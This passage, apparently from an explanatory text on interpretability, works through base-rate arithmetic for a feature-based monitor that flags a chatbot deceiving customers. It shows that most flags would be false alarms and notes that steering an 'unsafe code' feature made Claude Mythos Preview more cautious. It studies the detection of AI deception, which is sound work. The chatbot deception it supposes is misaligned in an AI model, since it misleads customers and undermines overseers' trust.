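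Her estimate would have dropped from 37% to 23% if strengthening the feature had changed nothing, which might happen with 40% of correct labels and 80% of incorrect ones. It would have dropped to 9% if the prediction had then failed too. Real answers can be harder to score. For example, when Anthropic strengthened the feature for "unsafe and risky code", Claude Mythos Preview became more cautious.

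Even a correct label would not show that the chatbot deceived this customer. Suppose the chatbot deceives someone in 100 of 100,000 conversations, and the company flags a conversation when the feature is more active than in 99% of ordinary conversations. Suppose this flags 80 of the 100 deceptive conversations. It would also flag about 1% of the 99,900 honest ones, or 999, so only 80 of the 1,079 flagged conversations, about 7%, would involve deception.

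Further checks could considerably raise the share of flagged conversations that involve deception. If the company read them and correctly dismissed 90% of the false alarms while keeping all the real cases, about 44% of those left would involve deception. The reader should therefore ask how many conversations the company flagged, how it chose this one, and what other evidence it has that the explanation was false.
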